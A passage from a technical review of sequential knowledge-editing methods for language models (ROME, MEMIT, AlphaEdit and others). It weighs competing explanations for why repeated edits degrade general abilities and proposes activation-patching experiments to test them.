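They suggest that this overfitting is one reason why edited models lose other abilities. Early stopping supports this for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, because it delayed the decline in their benchmark scores. But it made little difference for EMMET, even though EMMET overfitted the most. Overfitting also can't explain why MEMIT collapses so much earlier than AlphaEdit on this model, because the two methods gave their edited facts almost the same probability.

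Early stopping usually leaves the target closer to the matrix's current output, which makes the residual vₑ − Wkₑ and the weight change smaller. It therefore reduces norm growth and the shift along with overfitting, which makes their effects harder to separate. To isolate overfitting, a researcher could compare pairs of targets that have residuals of equal length but give the answer different probabilities. If overfitting itself causes damage, the target in each pair that makes the answer more probable should do more damage.

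### Damage to the dominant singular directions

In January 2026, *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* proposed that the crucial damage is to particular parts of the weight matrix. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the component of the incoming key along vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and adds that multiple of uᵢ to the output. The dominant parts are those with the largest σᵢ.

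The researchers first rebuilt Llama3-8B's feed-forward matrices from only their largest parts. Parts making up 5% of the sum of the singular values recovered 62.6% of the model's performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Guessing could produce a similar figure, because many GLUE tasks have only two possible answers. If the original model scored 80% on such tasks, a model that guessed would be right about half the time and so recover 62.5% of that performance.

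A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers divided the parts into ten groups, each with a tenth of the singular-value total, and added random noise that affected only the input directions vᵢ of one group at a time. The noise always had the same Frobenius norm. It sharply reduced performance when applied to the top two groups but had little or no effect when applied to the bottom three.

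But equal changes to the weights don't guarantee equal shifts. If ordinary keys point mainly along the dominant input directions, noise in those directions also moves the activations further, so shift size alone would predict the same result. The second version of the experiment largely avoids this problem by applying the noise to the output directions uᵢ. Random noise of a fixed norm should change the matrix's output by about the same distance on average, whichever group of these directions it affects. This version showed a similar trend, which suggests that shifts of equal size do different amounts of damage depending on their direction.

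The study used MEMIT for 20 rounds of 100 edits each, and general ability fell rapidly after round 10. By round 20, the edited matrix's dominant directions were nearly at right angles to the original ones. But a broader measure, which compares the dominant parts of the two matrices as a whole, dropped sharply only after about round 15. That drop came too late to have started the loss of general ability, though the gradual turning of individual directions might have.

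Dominant directions can also change without any damage to the original ones. Suppose a matrix has 3, 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and an edit adds 4 to the last entry. The third entry is now the largest, so the new dominant direction is at right angles to the old one and a comparison of the two gives zero. Yet inputs along the old dominant direction still produce exactly the same outputs. Something similar may happen under MEMIT. In GPT-J, the norm of one edited matrix was 53 times its original value after 2,000 edits, so the new dominant directions probably came from the edits. A better measure would be the length of (W′ − W)vᵢ for each original dominant direction vᵢ, which is zero for the diagonal matrix above.

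REVIVE, the editor add-on from the same study, removes the components of each update that involve a dominant input or output direction. With REVIVE, Llama3-8B kept an average of 86% of its GLUE performance after 10,000 edits. Its performance fell to near zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT alone and collapsed after 8,000 with AlphaEdit.

REVIVE also almost stopped the weights from growing. Over 10,000 MEMIT edits, the norm of the GPT-J matrix rose from 106 to 20,947 without REVIVE, but to only 163 with it. Its success therefore fits the norm account too. As with ENCORE, neighbouring facts were preserved less well than general abilities, and specificity was 62% for MEMIT with REVIVE.

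The GPT-J matrix's norm grew about 200-fold, but the sum of the absolute values of its weights (the L1 norm) grew less than sixfold. This is possible only if the growth was concentrated in a small fraction of the weights.

### Fragile low-variance directions

Ren and colleagues look for the weakness at the opposite end of the spectrum, in directions along which the feed-forward block's output activations normally vary very little. For a small edit, they approximate the change in activation as a linear function of the weight change and measure it with Rₖ. This measure correlated strongly with performance for ROME and MEMIT but not for AlphaEdit.

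Their theorem is that a change of a given size is relatively larger in a direction with less variation. This follows directly from the definition of Rₖ, which divides the change by the direction's usual size. If every edit pushes the activation the same way along such a direction, 1,000 edits produce 1,000 times the relative change of one edit. If the pushes have random signs, the factor is typically only about 32, the square root of 1,000.

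Ren and colleagues call their framework a falsifiable hypothesis and don't assume that the weak directions matter to the model's behavior. The framework explains damage only if later layers respond to the size of a change relative to the block's usual variation in that direction. Normalization doesn't make them respond this way, because it rescales the whole vector rather than each direction separately. The block's output is also added to a running sum, where the outputs of other layers may already vary a lot along the same direction. A change that is very large relative to the block's usual variation could therefore be within the normal range of what later layers receive.

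The published averages overstate how widespread the distortion is. At layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rₖ averaged 339 after a single edit, but almost all of that came from one direction, where Rₖ was about 1.38 million and the singular value may be mostly rounding error. The other directions averaged no more than about 4.

Long sequences of edits provide some support. After the last AlphaEdit edit, the alignment score at layer 30 was 0.962 for the top 10 directions but only 0.067 for the top 200, so the weaker directions seem to change first.

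The scores can't quite match the paper's definition, which is the cosine of the smallest angle between the original and edited sets of directions. Adding directions to both sets can't increase that angle, so the score for 200 directions could not be lower than the score for ten. The figures probably use the largest angle instead. In that case, 0.067 means that at least one of the 200 dimensions was almost completely lost, not that most of them were. A small change could also produce a low score by making directions with similar variances swap places near the cut-off.

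### Whether both ends of the spectrum can matter

The singular-direction account ranks directions by the size of the weights, while the low-variance account ranks them by how much the activations vary. The two rankings can differ because the outputs depend on the keys as well as the weight matrix.

For example, suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, so the first direction is dominant. If both coordinates of the keys have a standard deviation of 1, the outputs have standard deviations of 4 and 1, and the dominant direction also varies the most. If the keys' standard deviations are 0.1 and 3, the outputs' are 0.4 and 3. The dominant direction of the weights is then the low-variance direction of the activations, so the weakness lies in the same direction under both accounts.

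Both accounts could be true if they concern different directions. General abilities might depend mainly on the dominant directions, while edits might distort the weak ones proportionally more. The accounts conflict only over whether changes to the dominant directions or the weak ones cause the damage.

To separate the two accounts, a study would first measure how far the dominant output directions of W overlap with the high-variance directions of the activations. It could then sort the output directions into four groups (dominant or minor in the weights, high or low variance in the activations) and record how far each held-out activation moved within each group. Losing answers mainly on prompts with large movements along dominant directions, whatever their variance, would support the singular-direction account. Losing them mainly on prompts with large movements along low-variance directions,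 whether dominant or minor, would support Ren and colleagues' account. The output-noise experiment supports the singular-direction account if dominant directions also vary the most in Llama3-8B, but the study doesn't report whether they do.

### Noise that accumulates across edits

Cao and colleagues built DeltaEdit around interference between edits. A single edit changes the matrix by αβᵀ, where β determines how strongly a key triggers the edit and α is the vector it then adds to the output. For the key kₑ of an edited fact, Cao and colleagues define the noise from all the other edits as

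noiseₑ = ‖Σᵢ Δᵢkₑ‖² − ‖Δₑkₑ‖²

Noise grows if other edits respond to the key, or if the vectors they add overlap. On Llama3-8B and GPT2-XL, edit success fell as noise increased, and dropped sharply once noise passed a certain level.

The formula doesn't measure distance from the target. Suppose an edit is meant to move an output by (0, 1), and other edits move it by another vector of length 0.5.

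| Movement from other edits | Total movement | Noise | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.5) | (0, 1.5) | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| (0, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | −0.75 | 0.5 |

The last case has negative noise even though the other edits have undone half of the intended change. The length of Σᵢ Δᵢkₑ, leaving out the edit's own contribution, would be a better measure and would also work for held-out keys.

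When the accumulated changes respond too strongly to a new key, DeltaEdit restricts the new α to directions nearly at right angles to the earlier ones. Each edit still interferes, but the interference builds up more slowly. A hundred interfering movements of length 0.01 add up to a length of 1 if they point the same way, and 0.1 if they are at right angles to one another.

After 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B, the new answer was the model's first choice for 93.87% of edited facts under DeltaEdit and 77.07% under AlphaEdit, according to the results table. The gain of 43.52% stated in the paper's text doesn't match the table. On GPT2-XL, DeltaEdit reduced the noise only modestly but prevented much of the decline in edit success, so edit success doesn't depend only on the amount of noise.

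Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, use "noise" more loosely, to mean any unintended change to the weights. In GPT2-XL, the L1 norm of the edited matrix rose by 317% under ROME and 61% under MEMIT, while ordinary fine-tuning changed the norms of the layers they checked by at most 0.27%. In a PCA plot of value vectors for 200 prompts, vectors from the original and edited models formed separate groups, which moved back together as the researchers set more columns of the update to zero. Some of this movement is inevitable, because removing the whole update restores the original model.

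Their editor instead confines each new value to the coordinates that matter most for the edit. It preserved more than 70% of the tested general abilities in GPT2-XL and Llama3-8B. It works by making updates smaller, so this result doesn't distinguish noise from norm growth as the cause of the damage either.

Interference doesn't have to get worse with every edit. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied editors that remain stable for up to 20,000 edits, including UltraEdit and RLEdit. These editors standardise the gradients behind each update, using a running mean and standard deviation from all the edits so far. Removing this step made performance collapse. With the step in place, the editors did better on the second half of a sequence when they had already worked through the first half than when they started halfway through.

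Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, standardising the gradients and penalising large updates keeps the updates' norms bounded and makes successive updates nearly orthogonal. Either property could have prevented the collapse, the first under the norm account and the second under the noise account, so removing the step doesn't show which one did.

The accounts differ on which prompts should go wrong. Interference should do the most harm to prompts whose keys overlap with those of many edits, while an imbalance between layers should also affect unrelated prompts. Models edited with ENCORE and REVIVE largely keep their benchmark scores but lose many neighbouring facts. This could mean that both mechanisms are at work and that these editors control only the imbalance.

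### Single edits that disable the model

ROME's sudden collapses have a more mundane explanation, the mismatched keys in its published code, which computed

Δ = (vₑ − Wk°)(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹k°)

where kₑ is the prefix-averaged key and k° is the key of the bare prompt. If C is the identity matrix, kₑ is (1, 0) and k° is (0.1, 1), the divisor is 0.1. With kₑ in both places it would be 1, so the mismatch makes the weight change ten times larger for the same residual.

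Gupta and colleagues found these "disabling edits" by applying thousands of CounterFact edits to GPT-J one at a time, each to a fresh copy of the model. Some edits formed a separate cluster with unusually large weight changes. In sequential runs, the model collapsed as soon as one of them came up. After 5,000 sequential edits, the overall editing score was 57.53 with the published code and 80.20 with kₑ used throughout.

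A large, gradual decline remained with the corrected code. Specificity fell from an average of 80.62% after single edits to 59.52% after 5,000 sequential edits, and the other explanations still have to account for that loss.

A disabling edit would produce a large gap in a before-and-after plot and a strong correlation between shift and damage, even though a faulty formula caused the damage. Studies that used the published ROME code may include such cases. ROME's abrupt fall between 10 and 50 edits in the experiments by Ren and colleagues would fit this pattern, and checking the size of each weight update would show whether a single edit was responsible.

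### Predictions that separate the accounts

An account can replace the shift explanation only in the sense that something other than the size of the shift determines the damage.

| Account | Quantity to measure | Distinguishing prediction | Replaces or specifies the shift explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-norm growth | Edited layers' share of the blocks' total output length | At equal shift size, damage rises with this share | Specifies it: the shift matters because edited layers outweigh the others |
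| Overfitting | Probability of edited facts, and length of the residual | At equal residual length, more probable targets do more damage | Specifies it: gives an earlier cause of the shift |
| Dominant singular directions | Change in the matrix's output along each original dominant direction | Equal shifts do more damage along dominant directions | Replaces size with direction in the weights |
| Low-variance directions | Rₖ in the running sum, leaving out directions below the noise floor | Equal shifts do more damage along low-variance directions | Replaces absolute size with relative size |
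| Accumulated noise | Combined effect of all other edits on each key | Within one model, prompts whose keys overlap most with the edits lose the most answers | Specifies it: identifies which prompts shift |
| Disabling edits | Norm of each weight update | Collapse follows one outsized update and disappears with the corrected code | Replaces it, but only for ROME's sudden collapses |

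## Intervening to test whether the shift causes the damage

If the shift causes the damage, reducing the shift should reduce the damage, provided that nothing else relevant changes. Most published experiments reduce the shift by changing how an editor computes its weight updates, which makes that condition hard to meet. Experiments that leave the weights alone and alter the activations while the model runs can meet it more easily.

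### AlphaEdit's projection

AlphaEdit starts from a set of keys whose outputs an edit should not change. Put those keys in the columns of a matrix K₀. Any weight change M for which MK₀ = 0 then satisfies

(W + M)K₀ = WK₀

so every preserved key gives the same output as before. An ordinary update Δ doesn't have this property, but ΔP does if PK₀ = 0, and Fang and colleagues construct such a projection matrix P.

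They need the directions at right angles to all the preserved keys. K₀ has 100,000 columns, so they work with the smaller matrix K₀K₀ᵀ, which loses nothing. If K₀K₀ᵀu = 0, then uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = ‖K₀ᵀu‖² = 0, so u has no overlap with any column of K₀. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero become the columns of a matrix Û, and P = ÛÛᵀ. AlphaEdit then chooses Δ to minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

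where K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and target values of the new facts, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term writes the new facts, the second keeps the update small, and the third protects the earlier edits.

In the toy memory, W is the identity matrix and the edit should map (1, 0) to (1, 1). If (0.6, 0.8) is the only preserved key, the only direction at right angles to it is (0.8, −0.6). The exact edit along that direction adds to W a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, −0.75).

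| Key | After the ordinary edit | After the projected edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.25) |

The projection protects the preserved key completely, but it disturbs (0, 1), which was not in K₀ and which the ordinary edit left alone.

### Why the protection is only approximate

The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, which come from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and it is approximate even for those. Llama-3-8B's keys have about 14,000 coordinates, so 100,000 keys probably overlap at least slightly with every direction, leaving no eigenvalue at exactly zero. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero.

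For a direction u with eigenvalue λ, the squared overlaps between u and the preserved keys add up to λ. A weight change auᵀ moves the outputs for those keys by a total squared distance of λ‖a‖², so larger updates do more harm even under the same cut-off. If the program averages over keys rather than summing, the cut-off limits the average per key rather than the total, which is far looser. A key with a component of 0.05 along each of 14,000 permitted directions has a length of about 5.9, and the projection protects none of it. This may be why Yang and colleagues saw so little change when they turned the projection off.

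AlphaEdit also changes several layers, such as layers 4 to 8 in Llama3-8B. Changes to unprotected tokens in layer 4 alter the keys in later layers, and the guarantee no longer covers those altered keys.

### Adding the projection to other editors

Fang and colleagues added the projection to MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE, an editor that limits how sensitive the edited matrix is to small changes. Editing performance improved by an average of 28.24% and general ability by 42.65%. The shift also fell on all their measures, so shift and damage moved together, as the shift explanation predicts. (The main experiments used 2,000 edits, well before AlphaEdit's own decline at about 5,000.)

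However, the projection changes the size and spectrum of W as well as how far the edit shifts the preserved key. In the toy memory, the ordinary edit gives W a Frobenius norm of 1.73 and singular values of 1.62 and 0.62. The projected edit succeeds equally well but gives a norm of 1.44 and singular values of 1.43 and 0.18.

Edits with and without the projection can also differ in how well they succeed. With the penalty on the update's size, the projected edit moves (1, 0) only 39% of the way to its target, compared with 50% without the projection. In the real experiments, the method with the projection did better. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit, which uses the projection, had an efficacy of 98.90%, compared with 65.65% for MEMIT, which doesn't.

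### Norm-Anchor Scaling

Liu and colleagues aimed their intervention at weight growth. With C set to the identity, a ROME-style edit changes the matrix's norm by an exact amount:

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

Here v_old is the matrix's current output for the key k, and v_new is the target value. The first toy edit raises the squared norm from 2 to 3, because the squared length of v_new is 2 and that of v_old is 1.

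In the experiments, both values grew longer as the matrix grew, but v_new grew faster. Each edit therefore enlarged the matrix, which led the editor to compute a longer target for the next edit. This feedback produces roughly exponential growth. If the squared norm grew by 0.5% per edit, for example, it would increase about sevenfold in 400 edits.

Norm-Anchor Scaling breaks the loop by rescaling every target to a fixed length τ:

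v_new ← τ × v_new / ‖v_new‖

The researchers set τ by computing targets for 1,000 facts on the unedited model and taking their root-mean-square length, about 5.3 for Llama3-8B. If the matrix grows until its current output is longer than τ, the next edit shrinks it.

The activations stayed much closer to the original ones in the PCA plots, and the models could be edited more times before their scores dropped. The table shows how many CounterFact edits were made, one at a time, before the overall editing score fell to 60 or below.

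| Editor | Llama3-8B | With rescaling | GPT-J | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,800 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | Not reached in 20,877 | 17,000 | Not reached in 20,877 |

Liu and colleagues also checked whether rescaling weakens each edit. On 1,000 single edits to fresh copies of Llama3-8B, rescaling slightly raised MEMIT's score, from 88.46 to 89.16. Among the quarter of edits that it shortened most, the score fell from 92.98 to 91.81. These results suggest that rescaling does little harm to a first edit, but it must be much stronger after hundreds of edits, when the unconstrained targets have grown.

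One of their robustness tests is a promising starting point for studying the shift. They put the same 4,000 facts in three different orders, two of them sorted by how large an update each fact needed on the original model. After 300 MEMIT edits, the score was 85.87 in the default order and 84.88 with the smallest updates first, but the model edited with the largest updates first had collapsed to 51.52. Recording held-out activations before the scores diverged would show whether the shift grew faster in the model that later collapsed. However, the models had not received the same 300 facts, and their weight norms probably differed too.

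### Masking part of an edited layer

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a small set of weights that many different edits depend on. They made 3,000 ROME edits, each to a separate copy of the model, and trained a single mask that zeroes the same positions in every edited matrix. They trained it to restore the original answer while removing few weights and keeping the model's output close to the unedited model's.

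In GPT-2 XL, a mask covering 10% of the edited layer's weights made the original answer more probable than the new one again for 82% of 1,700 edits not used in training. It cut perplexity on WikiText-2 from 44.5 to 25.7, compared with 17.8 before editing. The residual-stream activations also moved back towards the original pattern.

The recovery in perplexity is less general than the reversal of edits.

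| Editor | Model | Before editing | After editing | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 17.80 | 44.51 | 25.68 |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 9.46 | 9.59 | 10.14 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.43 | 8.07 | 7.76 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 17.80 | 17.90 | 19.00 |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 9.46 | 10.78 | 12.53 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.43 | 7.66 | 7.74 |

Masking raised perplexity in four of the six cases. In LLaMA-3.2 under ROME, the five most heavily masked coordinates returned towards their original activations while perplexity got slightly worse. This is weak evidence against a simple link between shift and damage, unless the other coordinates moved away from their original activations.

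A few extreme edits may account for much of the improvement in GPT-2 XL. One edit raised perplexity to 21.8 million, and the mask reduced it to 55. Among 1,700 edits, that one alone would raise the mean above 12,000, so the average of 44.5 can't include it. Four other listed edits had perplexities between about 750 and 1,200, and masking reduced all of them to 35 or less. These cases resemble ROME's disabling edits more than gradual damage.

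### Why these interventions don't isolate the shift

The mask undoes the edit along with the damage, so perplexity might have improved however the edit was removed. The mask also lowers the norm of the edited matrix, changes its spectrum, and, by setting weights to zero, deletes some of what the model learned in training. A random mask of the same size would show how much of the effect depends on the chosen positions.

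Norm-Anchor Scaling limits the norm by design, and AlphaEdit's weights grow much less than MEMIT's. The smaller shift with these two methods could be a by-product of controlling the norm or the spectrum, as it could be with ENCORE's norm penalty and the filter in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*.

Tests of an editor that appears safe also need to check edit strength, since a model could look undamaged partly because the edit hardly applied to the test prompt. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) tested C-ROME, a version of ROME that uses prefixed keys throughout. The edited models stayed stable, but they mostly failed to produce the new answer for the facts that had made ordinary ROME collapse. Putting one of the random prefixes from editing before the test prompt raised efficacy on those facts to 100% in GPT-2 XL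 and GPT-J.

*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) kept the edited weights fixed and changed only the prompt. It introduced MEMENTO, a learned prefix that recovers an edited model's earlier answers. For Llama3 edited with MEMIT, the prefix recovered the original top answer in 84% of cases, compared with 62% for the mask. The norm and spectrum of the edited weights therefore can't by themselves prevent the old answers from returning. But the edits were meant to change these answers. Testing the prefix on unrelated questions that the edited model now gets wrong would come closer to explaining the damage.

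### Attention drift

The closest published tests on activations cover only damage on prompts that mention the edited subject. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, made single ROME edits to GPT-J, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location to New York. They measured how often the true answer was still more probable than the edit's new answer.

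| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A similar subject: "The Louvre Museum is located in" | 82.43% | 79.45% |
| The same, after a sentence stating the edited fact | 61.99% | 30.42% |
| Another property of the edited subject: "The color of Eiffel Tower is" | 79.73% | 11.94% |

To trace the cause, they saved the outputs of the edited model's blocks and copied some of them into the unedited model as it processed the same prompt. Each time, they replaced the outputs of one kind of block at one token, across six consecutive layers. On prompts that began with the edited fact, the edit lowered the right answer's probability by 5.26 percentage points. Copying feed-forward outputs lowered it by up to 4.59 points, and copying attention outputs lowered it by up to 3.74.

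These effects add up to more than the total effect because they lie along the same path. The edited feed-forward block writes a signal at the subject's token, and attention in the middle and upper layers carries it to the final token. The experiment alone can't show whether the signal's size or its direction causes the damage. Separating the two would require replacing the signal with a random one of the same size.

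Wang and colleagues use the term "attention drift" for the change in where the model attends. Drift in the attention weights correlated with the probability of the wrong answer, at 0.49 and 0.62 on the two affected kinds of prompt. They then restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers of the edited model. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54.0% on one kind of prompt and 89.6% on the other, and the probability of the right answer rose by 28.6% and 739.2%, respectively.

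The last figure is hard to reconcile with the main results. It would mean that, for questions about another property of the edited subject, the right answer's average probability rose from 3.29% to about 27.6%, three times its level before editing. The experiment may have used a different sample, or restoring the attention weights may have done more than undo the edit.

The researchers also added a penalty on attention drift to the editing process. It improved results on the two affected kinds of prompt by up to 130.9% and 295.8%, and reduced edit success by only 0.19%. Unlike the mask, the penalty therefore keeps edit strength nearly constant. This result seems to conflict with Holmov and colleagues' view that edits succeed through excess attention. Both findings could be right if an edit needs some extra attention but far less than ROME produces.

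*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) used similar methods to study superficial edits, where certain prompts make the edited model return to its old answer. The study substituted activations at the last token and traced the problem to specific attention heads in later layers. Disabling those heads partly fixed the problem in Llama3-8B-Instruct edited with ROME or MEMIT.

Attention drift may explain little of the damage after thousands of edits, because a typical held-out prompt contains no edited subject for the model to attend to.

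### A common design for cleaner tests

Let h be a token's activation in the unedited model at the output of the last edited layer, and h′ its activation at the same point in the edited model. The shift is δ = h′ − h. Since the two models have identical weights from the next layer onward, an experimenter can run the unedited model and replace h with h + g for any chosen change g.

1. Choose a checkpoint at which the model has lost some unrelated abilities but has not collapsed.
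2. Record h and h′ for every token of the held-out questions, with their answers included, so that both models process the same text.
3. Run the unedited model with h + g at every token, and compare the probabilities of right and wrong answers.
4. Check the two cases with known results. Setting g = δ must reproduce the edited model's answers, and g = 0 the original ones. Any other result points to a recording error.

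Fully restoring the original hidden representations must remove the damage, and adding the full shift to the unedited model must reproduce it, so only partial or altered shifts can be informative. Undoing part of the shift in the edited model is equivalent to adding the rest to the unedited model, because the later layers receive the same input either way. Weight norm, weight spectrum and edit strength can't differ between conditions, because every condition uses the same later layers and starts from the same edited model.

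| Change added to h | If the damage remains | If the damage mostly disappears |
|---|---|---|
| δ at some tokens only | The remaining tokens are enough to cause it | The restored tokens carry it |
| δ without certain directions | Those directions aren't needed | Those directions carry it, which supports direction over size |
| A random vector as long as δ | Supports size | Supports direction |
| δ from a different prompt | Typical shift directions do harm on any prompt | The match between shift and prompt matters |
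| δ minus the average shift | Supports individual movement, including changed geometry | Supports common movement, not changed geometry |

Wang and colleagues ran related experiments on single blocks and tokens, but no other published study appears to have run these tests on damage from weight edits. No study seems to have tested a random shift of equal size or removed only the average shift.

### Restoring some layers, tokens or directions

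Restoring activations inside the range of edited layers can show where the damage starts. Suppose an editing method has changed layers 4 to 8, and restoring the output of layer 4 recovers most of the lost answers. The edited matrices in layers 5 to 8 are still in place, so they do little harm when they receive normal inputs, and most of the damage starts at layer 4. This test doesn't separate the effect of the shift's size from the effect of its direction.

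Restoring some tokens has the same limit. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of language-model training, notes that replacing a token's whole activation over several layers shows where important information travels, but not which feature of the activation matters. A failed restoration is also ambiguous, because attention may bring the edited information back from tokens that were not restored.

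Removing the shift along only some directions tests the size account more directly. Suppose δ has length 10, and removing a component of length 2 brings back most of the lost answers. The remaining shift has length √96, or about 9.8, so size can't explain the recovery. The test could use directions that matter in the rival accounts, such as the dominant singular directions of the weights or the low-variance directions of the activations. For a fair comparison, the removed components should have equal length.

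Partial restoration can also leave an internal state with a mixture of restored and altered parts that neither model would produce, and this mixture might itself do harm. *RolloutFaith* (2026) discusses this problem in models that predict video-like sequences, and uses a matched random change to estimate the general effect of such mixing. The equivalent test in an edited language model is to remove a random component of the same length and count how many answers change.

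### Random shifts of equal size

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, provide a good model for the random control, although they did not study editing. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve maths problems step by step and copied single activations from that run into a run where the model had to answer at once. Many copies led the model to the right answer. To check that this depended on what the activation contained, they replaced each successful one with

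h̃ = ‖h‖ (α ĥ + √(1 − α²) û)

where ĥ is the original direction and û is a random direction at right angles to it. The length stays the same, and α sets the cosine similarity to the original.

| Similarity α | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still gave the right answer | 100.0% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

About a fifth of the successes therefore needed only a disturbance of the right size, and the rest depended on its direction. Without the last column, the researchers might have attributed every success to the activation's content.

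To adapt this to editing, the formula should apply to the shift δ rather than the whole activation h, because randomising h would destroy everything the model had computed about the prompt. The test should also include questions that the edit did not harm. Mehrafarin and colleagues used only patches that had already succeeded, which is why the first column is exactly 100%. With editing, a random shift might restore some lost answers and lose others, so measuring the net effect requires the full set of questions.

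A random direction is a weak control in a space this large. In the toy memory, the first edit moved (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6 and changed an answer that depended on whether the second number exceeded 1. A random shift of the same length in two dimensions would change that answer about 39% of the time. With 4,096 dimensions, a random shift typically has only 1/64 of its length along any one coordinate. Changing the answer would require a third of its length along the second coordinate, which is about 21 standard deviations and practically never happens.

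If random shifts do no harm, that rules out only the claim that any shift of that size is damaging. A stricter control would use random vectors that vary in the same way as the original activations, scaled to the length of δ. Using another prompt's shift, also rescaled, is stricter still, because it keeps the directions that editing tends to produce. If these controls do as much damage as the real shift, the size of the shift within the commonly used directions would be a good explanation of the damage.

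### Removing only the common movement

The average shift δ̄ is the movement of the cloud's centre, which appears in a plot as the gap between two separate clouds. To test whether this movement causes the damage, an experimenter subtracts δ̄ from every prompt's shift, leaving only each prompt's deviation from the average. δ̄ should be computed from prompts outside the test, so that the correction contains no information about the test questions.

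This test helps show whether changed geometry causes the damage, because R(D\*) ignores common movement and so stays as high as it was in the edited model. If the lost answers return anyway, the rearrangement that R(D\*) measures did not cause the loss. If they stay lost, the individual movements are enough to cause the damage, but they could do so by changing the geometry or by following harmful directions.

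The two parts of the shift usually differ in size, which alone could make one do more damage than the other when each is added separately to the unedited model. If the common part has length 8 and the individual movements have a root-mean-square length of 6, scaling the common part down to 6 makes the sizes equal. Any difference in damage would then have to come from the kind of movement.
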